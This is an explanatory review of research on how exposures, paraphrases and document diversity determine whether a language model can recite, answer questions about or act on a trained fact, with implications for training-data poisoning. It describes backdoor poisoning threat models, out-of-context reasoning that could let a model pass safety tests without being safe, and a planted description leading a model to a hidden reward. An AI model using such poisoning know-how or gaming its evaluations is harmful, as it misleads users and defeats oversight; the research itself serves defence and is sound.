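# How much repetition and paraphrase a language model needs before it can use a stated fact, and what this means for data poisoning

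## Storing a fact, answering questions about it, and acting on it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. The facts it can state without looking them up come from its training data. Since 2023, researchers have found that what a model can do with a fact depends heavily on how often, and in how many different forms, the fact appears in that data. Developers want to know how much restatement a new fact needs before a model can use it. Security researchers want to know this too because of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data to change what the finished model states as fact or how it behaves.

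### How developers train a language model

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The penalty at each position, called the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 4.6 when p is 0.01 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Once a model predicts a sentence that well, further training on it barely changes the weights. As *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out, the procedure deals only with the next token and doesn't treat questions, answers or users as separate things.

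Pretraining is the first and largest run of this kind, on general text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and the result is called a base model. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) pretrained the largest of six open models on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. The team then continued with about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text, still using next-token prediction, in a stage it calls mid-training.

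Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised finetuning, the dataset typically consists of dialogues in which an assistant answers well, and the model still learns by predicting the next token. Post-training covers all the stages after pretraining that turn a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that runs commands and operates other software. It includes supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

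Many experiments on how models learn facts add the facts by finetuning because pretraining a new model costs much more. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) warn in *Taken out of context* that these experiments may overstate or understate how well a model can retrieve facts it learned in pretraining. A large, varied pretraining corpus could make a fact harder to retrieve, because there is more to search through, or easier, because the model has richer knowledge to connect it to.

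### Descriptions and demonstrations

Suppose a company wants an assistant called Tern to answer in metric units. It could add the sentence "Tern gives all measurements in metric units" to the training data. This sentence is a description, which states what is true or what a model does without showing the model doing it. The company could instead add demonstrations, such as transcripts in which a user asks Tern how wide a door is and Tern replies that most are about 80 centimeters. Demonstrations contain the behavior itself, usually as a prompt followed by the response that the model should imitate, and they don't need to mention the metric system.

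Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, use both words in this sense. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, write "declarations" instead of "descriptions". Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic, in *Teaching Claude Why*, similarly distinguish chat transcripts from synthetic document finetuning, which means finetuning on many model-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Their documents include short stories about an AI that behaves admirably, which are hard to classify because they are prose about an AI but narrate its conduct instead of stating a rule.

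### Reciting, answering, acting and drawing consequences

A model that has trained on the sentence about Tern may be able to recite it, completing "Tern gives all measurements in" with "metric units". It may be able to answer a question worded differently from the training text, such as which system of measurement Tern prefers, which researchers call knowledge extraction. It may act on the fact by replying in centimeters when a prompt addresses it as Tern and asks how wide a door is, without mentioning units. It may also draw consequences from the fact, for instance that a cake recipe from Tern will give the oven temperature in Celsius, which requires also knowing that Celsius is the metric temperature scale. Acting on the fact and drawing consequences from it are both cases of out-of-context reasoning, the use of a fact from training that does not appear in the prompt. Both would be far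 easier if the prompt included the sentence about Tern.

A model's success at storing a fact is weak evidence that it can answer questions about the fact, which is in turn weak evidence that it can act on it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) give the example of a model that can complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" but cannot say which city Lincoln was born in, and they produced the same failure on a large scale with invented biographies. This can happen because training raises the probability of the right token after the exact words that precede it in the document, so a model can bring its loss close to zero without making the fact available after any other words.

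Acting on a fact is even harder for a model than answering questions about it. Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of chatbots, without examples of the chatbots' responses, and found that the models recalled a description more easily than they followed it.

A model can recall a fact perfectly and still fail to draw a simple conclusion from it. In a companion paper on what they call knowledge manipulation, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models until they could give every person's birth month correctly, then asked whether that month was even-numbered. Even after finetuning on 25,000 sample questions and answers, the models failed unless they learned to write out the month before judging it. Writing the month puts it in the text the model is continuing, which makes the remaining step easy. A model can therefore pass a test that allows written reasoning but fail on the same questions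 when it must answer immediately.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, measured a similar gap in six models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They took facts from biomedical and academic databases, finetuned the models on them as questions and answers, then tested the models on questions that chain two facts together. For example, a model learned that the embryo expresses the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question was which drug targets the genes that the embryo expresses. Across models and databases, accuracy was at least 97% on the trained questions and between 5% and 18% on the chained ones.

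The model had often stored the knowledge it failed to use. When Dai and colleagues copied its internal representation of the entity in the question from one layer to another, choosing the most effective layers, accuracy on chained questions rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. They suggest that once a model has memorized a fact, the loss becomes too small to move the fact to where the model could use it for reasoning. But they trained and tested recall of each fact in the same single wording, so their high recall figure measures recitation. The experiment also doesn't show whether training on several wordings of each fact would have closed the gap.

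Models that can recall a fact sometimes also answer questions about it and act on it. Kutasov and colleagues finetuned models on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's written account of the character it wants its Claude models to have. Models that scored higher on factual recall also did better on open-ended questions and on a test of whether the model resorts to blackmail. The researchers had worried that a model would learn to recite the text without behaving accordingly. The training documents were numerous and varied, and a round of ordinary chat transcripts followed them, so the result is little evidence about the effect of a bare sentence repeated many times. The models also still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". In the invented example, a model could likewise know what Tern does without taking itself for Tern.

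### Exposures, wordings and documents

"More restatement" can mean more exposures, more paraphrases or more diverse documents. An exposure is one occurrence of a fact in training, in new or repeated wording, so a fact can have far more exposures than distinct wordings. A paraphrase restates the fact in different words or a different order. Document diversity is the variety in the kinds of text, topics and contexts in which the fact appears.

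Suppose one dataset repeats a single product note about Tern 300 times, and another contains 300 different paraphrases of that note. Both have 300 exposures and the same document diversity, but the second has 300 times as many wordings. A third dataset uses only 60 of the paraphrases and puts each of them in a manual, a news item, an advertisement, a forum reply and a cookery blog. It also has 300 lines, but with 60 wordings and more document diversity than the other two.

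| 300 lines about Tern | Exposures in one pass | Distinct wordings | Kinds of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product note, copied | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| 300 paraphrases, all product notes | 300 | 300 | 1 |
| 60 paraphrases, each in five settings | 300 | 60 | 5 |

A second pass over any of these datasets doubles the number of exposures to each fact but adds no new wordings. Document length also matters, because a fact can appear in a 20-token line or a 1,000-token article. A budget of 1,000 tokens covers 50 such lines but only one such article, whereas a budget set in documents covers the same number of either.

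Researchers often vary wording and document type together. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) uses 200 to 300 generated texts per invented entity in each language, averaging about 20 tokens each. They take the form of blog posts, news items, advertisements and forum replies, because facts in real corpora are scattered across such sources. This is a sensible way to imitate the web, but it cannot separate the effect of varying the document type from the effect of varying the wording.

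Research on retrieval, where a model reads documents when it answers and no training takes place, separates the effect of varied wording from that of extra information more cleanly. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) compares up to five exact copies of a document with the same number of paraphrases and the same number of documents from different genres. The paraphrases had to keep all the information and add none, while each document from a different genre added material of its own. In training, too, varied texts about Tern will almost always contain details that the bare sentence lacks, so an apparent benefit of variety may partly be a benefit of extra information.

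### What a poisoner controls

A poisoner can control text and little else. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, assume an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples in any way they like. The examples may be in the pretraining data, which come largely from the public web, or in the finetuning data, which developers often gather through outside contractors. The attacker wants to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until some feature of the input, called the trigger, activates the planted behavior.

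Researchers score such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of triggered test prompts on which the planted behavior appears within a stated number of attempts. The number of attempts greatly affects this rate. A behavior that appears in 5% of independent attempts at a prompt will appear at least once in 32 attempts about 81% of the time.

Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows less than many real insiders would. The attacker does not know the model's architecture, its other training data, the training settings or the chat template, which is the fixed pattern of markers that separates a user's words from the assistant's. The attacker can add documents with any content to the pretraining corpus, up to 0.1% of its tokens, and the documents land at random positions. This allowance is still generous, since it comes to 100 million tokens in the 100-billion-token corpus used in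 their experiments. After pretraining, the developer post-trains the model on clean data.

An attacker who posts on the open web cannot even be sure the text will enter the training corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who posts comments on other people's sites. Site owners decide whether strangers may post, crawler operators decide what to copy from the page, and model developers decide what to filter out. The attacker can test a draft against publicly released filters but cannot choose which pages end up in the training data.

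An attacker who wants to spread a false claim may only need the model to give the planted answer to a reworded question, but one who wants an agent to run a command needs the model to act on the planted fact.

Descriptions seem a less efficient way to change a model's behavior than demonstrations. A demonstration trains the wanted response directly, because its loss falls only as the model gets better at producing that response, whereas a model trained on a description has to learn the behavior from statements about it. Meinke and Evans found that descriptions had a weak effect when demonstrations contradicted them. They finetuned a chat model on refusals to give medical advice, together with statements that it should give advice about certain body parts, using 200 phrasings of each statement. The statements made advice more likely, but only by the equivalent of raising its probability from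 1% to 3%.

A planted demonstration has to imitate a conversation whose format the attacker cannot see, whereas a description can be ordinary prose. Descriptions need restating, but a language model can easily write hundreds of paraphrases. The attacker is limited mainly by the number of places in the corpus where they can insert text. Descriptions would therefore take little extra work if they needed only different wordings in the same number of places as demonstrations, but they could be impractical if they needed many more places.

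## September 2023: biographies that models could recite but not use

A model that correctly answers where Abraham Lincoln was born may have learned this from a biography or from the same question and answer in its training data. Nobody can search a web-scale corpus for every form the question might take, so it is hard to tell from an ordinary model how facts in prose become answers. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people and training models from scratch on text about them.

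### The biographies and the test

Each person had a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. A program drew the first five attributes at random from 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. The work city was the location of the employer's headquarters. The program then wrote a six-sentence biography that gave the attributes in this order, picking each sentence from about 50 templates. The full name appeared only in the first sentence, and the other five used a pronoun. The biographies averaged 73 tokens.

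Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million weights on these biographies for about 540 passes. They then finetuned it on six questions and answers about each of 50,000 people, such as which company the person worked for. To test it, they asked the same six questions about the other 50,000 and counted only exact answers as correct. The finetuning had taught the model the format of the questions, so a wrong answer about someone in the second group was unlikely to come from misunderstanding the question.

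After pretraining, when the model read a biography up to the point where an attribute began, it predicted the attribute's first token correctly more than 99% of the time. After full finetuning, it answered the questions it had trained on almost perfectly, but its accuracy on questions about the other 50,000 people was 9.7%. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, and poorly on everything else. Some of its other correct answers may have been guesses, since 13.7% of the people worked in New York.

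More training and a larger model didn't help. A model with 682 million weights, or about 6,800 for every person, still failed after 1,350 passes. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether finetuning was overwriting facts that the model had stored in a usable form. They finetuned with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Accuracy rose only slightly, so overwriting could not have been the main cause.

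### Varying the wording and the order

Next, Allen-Zhu and Li changed the biographies and kept the model and the length of training the same. In some versions they gave each person five biographies with newly chosen templates. In others they shuffled the six sentences, keeping the full name at the start.

| Biographies per person | Wording | Sentence order | Accuracy on the other 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
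| 1 | One version | Same for everyone | 9.7% |
| 1 | One version | One random order per person | 4.4% |
| 5 | One version | Five random orders per person | 70% |
| 5 | Five versions | Same for everyone | 41% |
| 5 | Five versions | Five random orders per person | 96.6% |

Training length was fixed, so each person came up about 540 times whether they had one biography or five. With five, each version appeared about 108 times. The rise from 9.7% to 96.6% therefore came from varying the biographies rather than from more exposures.

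The text about each person also had to vary. Accuracy fell to 4.4% when each person's facts appeared in a single random order, which varied the order between people but not for any one person. It rose to 70% when each person's sentences appeared in five different orders, even though their wording never changed.

Adding French translations also raised accuracy, to about 40%. Replacing pronouns with the person's full name helped too, by an amount that depended on the other changes. Allen-Zhu and Li also had Llama, a language model from Meta, write freer biographies of about 50 words each. A model trained on one of these per person answered only 10.0% of questions correctly, so the failure was not limited to biographies written from templates.

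### Why a fixed order keeps facts away from the name

Suppose a model is trained on this biography: "Mara Quill Benton was born on May 3, 1961. She works at Northway Freight." When the model has to predict "Northway", the text before it contains both the name and the birth date. If the model learns to predict the employer from the date alone, further passes do little to tie the employer to the name, because the loss is already close to zero. A question about where Mara Quill Benton works contains her name but not her birth date, so the link between date and employer doesn't help the model answer it.

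Suppose the training data also contain the sentences in the opposite order: "Mara Quill Benton works at Northway Freight. She was born on May 3, 1961." Here, "Northway" comes before the date, so the model can predict it only from the name, and training strengthens the link between the name and the employer. The model can use that link to predict the employer in both versions of the biography, and needs it to answer the question.

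In the full biographies, the name is even less necessary for predicting the employer. Each birth date belongs to about 1.5 people on average, but there are more than 13 million combinations of birth date and birth city, so the two facts together identify over 99% of the 100,000 people. In a fixed-order biography, the university and major also come before the employer.

If the same biography recurs hundreds of times, its exact wording can also identify the person. This may be why rewording and shuffling each helped and worked best together. Rewording makes phrases unreliable as cues, and shuffling makes the preceding facts unreliable, so the name is the only cue that is always there. An attribute doesn't have to come directly after the name for shuffling to help. Five random orders put the employer first at least once for only about 60% of people, but they change which facts come before it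 for nearly everyone.

The explanation also fits the higher accuracy on birth dates, which came before every other attribute in the fixed order. It doesn't account for that accuracy being only 33%.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the explanation with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal state at a chosen position in the text, while leaving the model almost unchanged. If a probe can identify someone's employer before the biography mentions any attributes, the model must have retrieved the employer from the name.

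For the model trained on one fixed-order biography per person, the probe identified the employer 99.5% of the time at the token just before the employer's name, but only about 2% of the time at earlier positions, hardly better than always guessing the most common employer. For the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was nearly 100% accurate from the first position tested, before any attribute had appeared.

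Probing also shows why a single shuffle failed. At the first position, the probe identified the birth city for 19.2% of people. A random order puts the birth city first for one person in six, or 16.7%, so the model could retrieve it there for few people beyond those whose birth city came next in the text.

In another test, Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled the biographies but kept some pairs of sentences in a fixed order, such as always putting the university before the major. The probe was much better at identifying the major once the text had mentioned the university. The model had learned to use one attribute to predict the next wherever the order allowed it. Another probe read the model's internal state when the input was only a name, and its accuracy closely tracked the share of questions that the finetuned model answered correctly.

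*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves that a much simpler model can also store facts that stay inaccessible after finetuning. In its analysis, extraction improves with more pretraining entries per fact and more finetuning examples, but gets harder as the number of ways to express relations grows.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) gives evidence from models trained on real text that how a model stores a fact matters, beyond whether the model can recall it. Mehri and Schütze started with relations that models already knew, such as which continent a city is in. They replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. After finetuning a model on some of the cities, they tested it on others. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris could get Munich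 right only by using its knowledge that both cities are in Europe.

Before finetuning, Mehri and Schütze had measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the model's representation of the name, for 70 relations in eleven models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Within each model, the probe's accuracy on a relation had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with success on the new version of that relation. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how often the names occurred in pretraining text, and the size of the relation. They didn't vary the pretraining text, so the evidence that varied wording makes models store facts in a form a probe can read still comes from the biography experiments.

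### Mixing questions into pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li found two ways for a model to answer questions about people who had only one biography each. In the first, they trained a new model on all the biographies together with questions about half the people, instead of saving the questions for finetuning. This model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, although their biographies still had one wording and a fixed order. With the Llama-written biographies, the figure was 77.7%.

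The order in which the model learned suggests why this worked. It first learned the answers to the training questions, and then the biographies of the people in them. A question gives the model little besides a name, so training on questions links attributes directly to names. The model became accurate on the other half's biographies only later, and on questions about those people after that. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers.

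Unlike an ordinary pretraining corpus, however, their mixture consisted mostly of questions and answers. These made up about 80% of its tokens, and accuracy was lower when that share was smaller. They note that only 2% of the original Llama's training tokens came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

### How well-documented people help the others

The other way was to add 100,000 more invented people, whom Allen-Zhu and Li call celebrities, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies. The original 100,000, the "minority", kept one biography each, with its sentences in a random order. The researchers pretrained a model on both groups, finetuned it on questions about celebrities only, and then asked it about the minority.

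Accuracy on the minority rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the training data about them had not changed. With Llama-written biographies, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probes showed that the model now linked the minority's attributes more directly to their names.

The extra text had to resemble the text about the minority. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrity biographies with Wikipedia articles and books, the model still struggled with questions about the minority. Celebrity biographies also helped less when their format differed from that of the minority biographies, for example when only the minority biographies had their sentences in a fixed order.

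Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, offer a partial explanation. They trained small models on similar biographies and measured their progress throughout training. The models quickly learned which attribute values were common, then plateaued for a long time before making progress on individual people. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

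During the plateau, the models were learning which earlier words to use when making a prediction. Language models do this through a mechanism called attention, which carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention to the name increased during the plateau. When they gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared. Once a model attends to the name, correcting an error in predicting the employer changes what the model stores about that name, instead of spreading the change over irrelevant words.

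If this skill carries over from one person to another, a model can learn it from people who appear often and use it for everyone else. Consistent with this, the plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, but too much imbalance was harmful, probably because of overfitting. Zucchet and colleagues suggest the benefit may have been larger in the original experiment because the minority there had only one biography each, whereas their own models never saw the same biography twice.

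Because of the celebrity effect, an attacker may not have to supply all the variety. If a corpus already contains many varied texts about comparable products or people, a planted statement in the same style could need fewer rewordings to become usable. The experiments did not show this for an actual poison, and the failure with Wikipedia and books suggests that general text would not be enough.

### What changes in larger pretrained models

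The biography models were far smaller than today's assistants, and in the main experiments they were trained only on biographies. Most of the text came from templates. The attributes were random, which made for a clean test of storage because a model could not use general knowledge to narrow down an answer. Real facts, however, are usually related to other things a pretrained model has learned.

Later experiments on pretrained models found a milder form of the same kind of failure. The closest replication is by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*. They invented 1,000 people with five attributes each and continued pretraining two existing models on their biographies. They then finetuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half, wording each test question in five ways.

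After finetuning on questions, Qwen 2 (1.5 billion weights) answered 52.8% correctly with a single biography per person, and Llama 2 (7 billion) answered 89.6%. With three wordings, they answered only slightly more, 54.5% and 94.2%. Varying the wording had made more difference to the smaller model before this finetuning, raising its accuracy from 7.1% to 24.9%. Previous pretraining is probably one reason the results with one wording were much better, but Zhu and colleagues also used a hundredth as many people, which may have made the task easier.

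Real articles are harder to learn from. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about 2023 films. The 7-billion-parameter model learned to predict the articles almost perfectly, yet after finetuning on questions about other films it answered only 30.3% of the test questions correctly, up from 9.5% before training on the articles. The 70-billion-parameter model rose from 17.2% to 46.4%. With the relevant article in the prompt, the two models scored 72.2% and 78.2%, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain most of the failures.

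Jiang and colleagues think their models did better than the biography models because ordinary pretraining data already include many questions and answers, from which a model learns to retrieve what it has stored. Mixing the articles with the training questions raised accuracy further, to 39.4% for the smaller model and 57.1% for the larger, a much smaller gain than Allen-Zhu and Li got from mixing.

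The benefit of paraphrases is also smaller on real text. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on Wikipedia articles that contain the answers to a set of obscure questions. Accuracy on the questions was 7.4% before training, 15.9% after repeated training on the original articles and 25.7% after training on paraphrases. It was 47.9% after training on model-written questions and answers about the articles. Some of the model-written questions may have covered the same facts as the test, so this result doesn't show how far practice on some facts helps with others.

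The effect of paraphrases can also depend on the batch size, which is the number of text sequences a model processes before each update of its weights. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 32 billion weights on scientific papers, legal opinions and medical case reports, using different batch sizes. With small batches, paraphrases helped models with at least 7 billion weights but slightly harmed the smallest model. At a batch size of 256, the advantage for factual recall reversed in the models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Allen-Zhu and Li used a batch size of 96, so their large gain may depend partly on that setting.

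Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, go further and argue that a pretrained model can make good use of facts it has learned by rote. They trained models on lines that each held a name, a meaningless marker and an answer, such as the name of the person's mother. After 20 passes, a model with 1.5 billion weights answered ordinary questions about these facts correctly 36% of the time. After they finetuned it for one pass on half the facts, using one ordinary wording per relation, its accuracy across ten other wordings rose to 76%. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion weights, also improved substantially.

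More memorization helped in these experiments. In one test on invented authors and their books, a model that had made 3 passes over the facts scored 35% on new wordings after finetuning, and one that had made 20 passes scored 98%. The biographies seemed to show the opposite, possibly because their training lines had a different format. Here, only the name and the marker came before each answer, so the model had no other attribute to link the answer to. A short, self-contained statement that names its subject may therefore need fewer rewordings than a fact in the middle of a longer text.

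The gap between storing and using facts persists in much larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article text that precedes it. It counted a fact as known if the model could correctly answer four questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse, for example by naming a club and asking which band first played there.

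The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When they had to answer without writing out their reasoning first, they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Obscure facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the difference in recall was often more than 25 points. Popular facts appear on the web more often and in more wordings than obscure ones.

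## September 2023: chatbots described in training but never shown in action

The biography models only had to state facts. In the same month, Berglund and colleagues published a harder test, in which a model had to behave in a way that its training data described but never showed. They studied this skill as a simple part of an ability that could undermine safety testing. Papers and code explaining how developers test models end up in training data, and a model that could act on those explanations might pass a test without being safe.

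### Seven chatbots

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. One, Pangolin, answers in German. Another gives wrong answers, and a third replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". Of the other four, one gives the antonym of an adjective, one gives a country's international calling code, one picks out the name in a tweet, and one judges whether a fragment of a poem is positive or negative.

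The researchers finetuned models, mainly the largest GPT-3, on descriptions of the chatbots. This GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and had no earlier training in following instructions. Each test prompt named a chatbot and gave it an input, without mentioning its task. The score was the share of correct responses, averaged over the seven chatbots with 100 inputs each. GPT-3 scored 2% before finetuning. The researchers also read sample outputs to check that the model wasn't writing out the description before responding, which would have made the test easier.

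GPT-3 could already do most of these things when a prompt asked for them. It could write German, for instance, so finetuning only had to connect that ability to the name Pangolin. Teaching a behavior that was new to the model would probably be harder.

### Copies and paraphrases

In the first experiment, the training data contained 300 identical copies of one description per chatbot. The researchers trained for up to five passes, or 1,500 exposures to each description. One pass worked better than five. The best score was 6%, up from 2%, and the researchers attribute even this small rise to noise in the automatic grading of one task.

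They then replaced the copies with paraphrases. They wrote five versions of each description by hand, had ChatGPT produce more in varied styles until they had 300, and checked that none contained an example of the behavior. After one pass over these, which gave it as many exposures as one pass over the copies, GPT-3 scored 17%.

Berglund and colleagues also varied the share of paraphrases while keeping the dataset size fixed. Accuracy stayed at the baseline with copies only, but was significantly higher when 10% of the lines were paraphrases, or about 30 of the 300 lines per chatbot. These runs also included some demonstrations of other chatbots, so they don't show that 30 paraphrases would be enough on their own.

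The paper concludes that paraphrasing was "necessary and sufficient" in this setup. It was necessary because models trained on copies failed even when the data included demonstrations of other chatbots, and sufficient because paraphrases raised accuracy above the 2% baseline without any demonstrations. The resulting 17% is still far too low for a model to behave reliably as described. A model that always responded correctly as one chatbot and never as the other six would score 14%.

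The experiment doesn't show which property of the paraphrases helped. ChatGPT changed both the words and their order, and sometimes added details. The result would fit the explanation from the biographies, that varied text leaves the name as the only reliable cue, but Berglund and colleagues didn't test it here.

When the researchers mixed ordinary web pages into the finetuning data, accuracy fell slightly, and the drop was still modest when web pages made up 80% of the mixture. The other 20% was still about chatbots, a much higher concentration than an attacker could expect in a pretraining corpus.

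### Demonstrations of other chatbots

Accuracy rose further when the training data included auxiliary demonstrations, which show chatbots not in the test. Berglund and colleagues added three chatbots that the data both described and showed in action, with 50 demonstrations each. In each demonstration, the chatbot first stated its rule and then followed it. The model could learn from these demonstrations that a chatbot's description predicts its responses, and apply this to the seven chatbots it had never seen respond.

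With these 150 demonstrations among 3,000 descriptions, the largest GPT-3 averaged 37%. The average hides large differences between tasks:

| Described behavior | Smallest GPT-3 | Largest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply with one fixed sentence | 60% | 100% |
| Give the antonym | 0% | 70% |
| Give the calling code | 0% | 60% |
| Judge the sentiment | 10% | 10% |
| Pick out the name | 0% | 10% |
| Answer in German | 0% | 0% |
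| Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

Only the chatbot whose description contains its entire reply got a perfect score. A model can produce that reply by reciting part of the description, but to answer in German it has to apply the description to each new question. Seven tasks are too few to establish a rule, but judging by the table, a planted description could teach a model a fixed output more easily than a general way of behaving.

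As with the celebrity biographies, training on some cases helped the model use facts about others. Ordinary web text probably contains many descriptions of software alongside examples of what it does, but this experiment can't show whether such text would make a planted description more usable.

Larger models did better, with the four GPT-3 models averaging 10%, 14%, 29% and 37% from smallest to largest. The trend held for a separate set of tasks. This was partly because larger models were better at the tasks themselves, since small models also struggled when the description was in the prompt. By contrast, Meinke and Evans found that descriptions had a weak influence that grew surprisingly little with model size.

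The wording of the test prompt mattered about as much as model size. The largest GPT-3 scored between 5% and 42% across seven prompt formats, and did best with the one used in the auxiliary demonstrations. Berglund and colleagues added a worked example from another chatbot to two of the formats, as a hint that the model should act on what it had learned. Accuracy fell from 34% to 8% with one format and from 19% to 5% with the other.

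The researchers tested recall separately by asking what each chatbot does, using prompts that the models had not seen in training, and looking for keywords in the answers. With enough data, even the smallest model recalled the descriptions about as well as it could, but small models improved much less at acting on them. A developer who has some idea of what to ask may therefore be able to detect a planted description by questioning the model before the description affects its behavior.

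### Facts spread over several documents

A harder version of the test replaced the chatbot's name in the prompt with a description, such as "the assistant from the company Latent" for Pangolin. Some training documents said that Latent makes Pangolin, and others said that Pangolin answers in German, but none connected Latent with German. The model had to combine the two facts without writing out any reasoning.

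The best score was 9%, from a Llama model with 13 billion weights, even though the researchers had paraphrased both kinds of document. Most successes were on the German task. With one prompt format, GPT-3 models answered in German for most inputs, although the largest had scored zero on German in the easier test, which used a different format. That zero doesn't prove that the model had learned nothing usable about Pangolin, because a behavior can appear with one prompt format but not another.

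In another experiment, the training data included conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented news outlets. For 40 of the chatbots, it also included an unsourced description that agreed with one of the outlets. The researchers then asked GPT-3 what the other 20 chatbots do. When one outlet had matched the unsourced description for 75% of the 40 chatbots, the model gave that outlet's version 92% of the time. When each outlet had matched it for half of them, the model gave one outlet's version 60% of the time and the other's 40%.

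A false statement may therefore have less effect if it comes from a source that other training data contradict, and more if it appears to come from a reliable one. This experiment measured only recall, and early attempts to test whether models would also act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

### Descriptions that led a model to a hidden reward

The scores so far measure how often a model acts on a description immediately after finetuning. Berglund and colleagues also tested the effect of subsequent reinforcement learning. They finetuned a Llama model with 7 billion weights on descriptions of ten chatbots, including 300 paraphrases about Pangolin. They trained a control model the same way but left out the Pangolin descriptions, which made up less than 10% of the first model's data.

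Both models then went through reinforcement learning on prompts that asked, in English, how Pangolin would respond to a request for a film review. The reward was

R = s + 10g,

where s is a score from 0 to 1 for how positive the review was, and g is 1 if the review was in German and 0 otherwise. The prompts mentioned neither part of the reward. A glowing review in English could earn at most 1, and any review in German earned at least 10.

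The control model learned to write more positive reviews and leveled off at an average reward of 0.94, but it never learned to answer in German, which earned a higher reward. The model trained on the Pangolin descriptions answered in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its average reward reached 9.16. These averages cover 50 runs per condition.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviors that a model produces at least occasionally. A model that never answers an English request in German never receives the larger reward for doing so. The descriptions only had to make German answers frequent enough for some to be rewarded. In the earlier test, a Llama model of the same size had answered in German as Pangolin 9% of the time, which is a low rate but more than enough for reinforcement learning.

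The descriptions had less influence once the rewards were shaping the model's behavior. After training, the model also answered in German somewhat more often than before when a prompt named other chatbots, including one that the data described as speaking Spanish. It still did so much less often than when it answered as Pangolin.

This is a toy case, and the training data did include demonstrations of another chatbot answering in French. Still, it shows that a description isn't harmless just because the model rarely acts on it before reinforcement learning. If later training happens to reward the described behavior, a weak tendency can become the model's usual response. The experiment provides no evidence that a planted tendency would survive later training that ignored or penalized it.

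### Rewordings that all run in the same direction

While working on the chatbot experiments, the researchers noticed that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not learn to complete "B is" with "A", even when the training sentences are paraphrased. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Reversal Curse*.

They invented celebrities and gave each a unique description, such as being the director of a particular film. For 30 of them, the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description always came first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all of which kept the original order. After finetuning the largest GPT-3, the researchers tested it on wordings that it hadn't seen:

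| Order in training | Same order in the test | Reverse order in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. Accuracy in the reverse order was no better than naming people at random, and the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Using a larger dataset, other training settings or other models made no difference. Adding 30 more celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders made no difference either, though it could have taught the model that such sentences are reversible. But models such as GPT-4 easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

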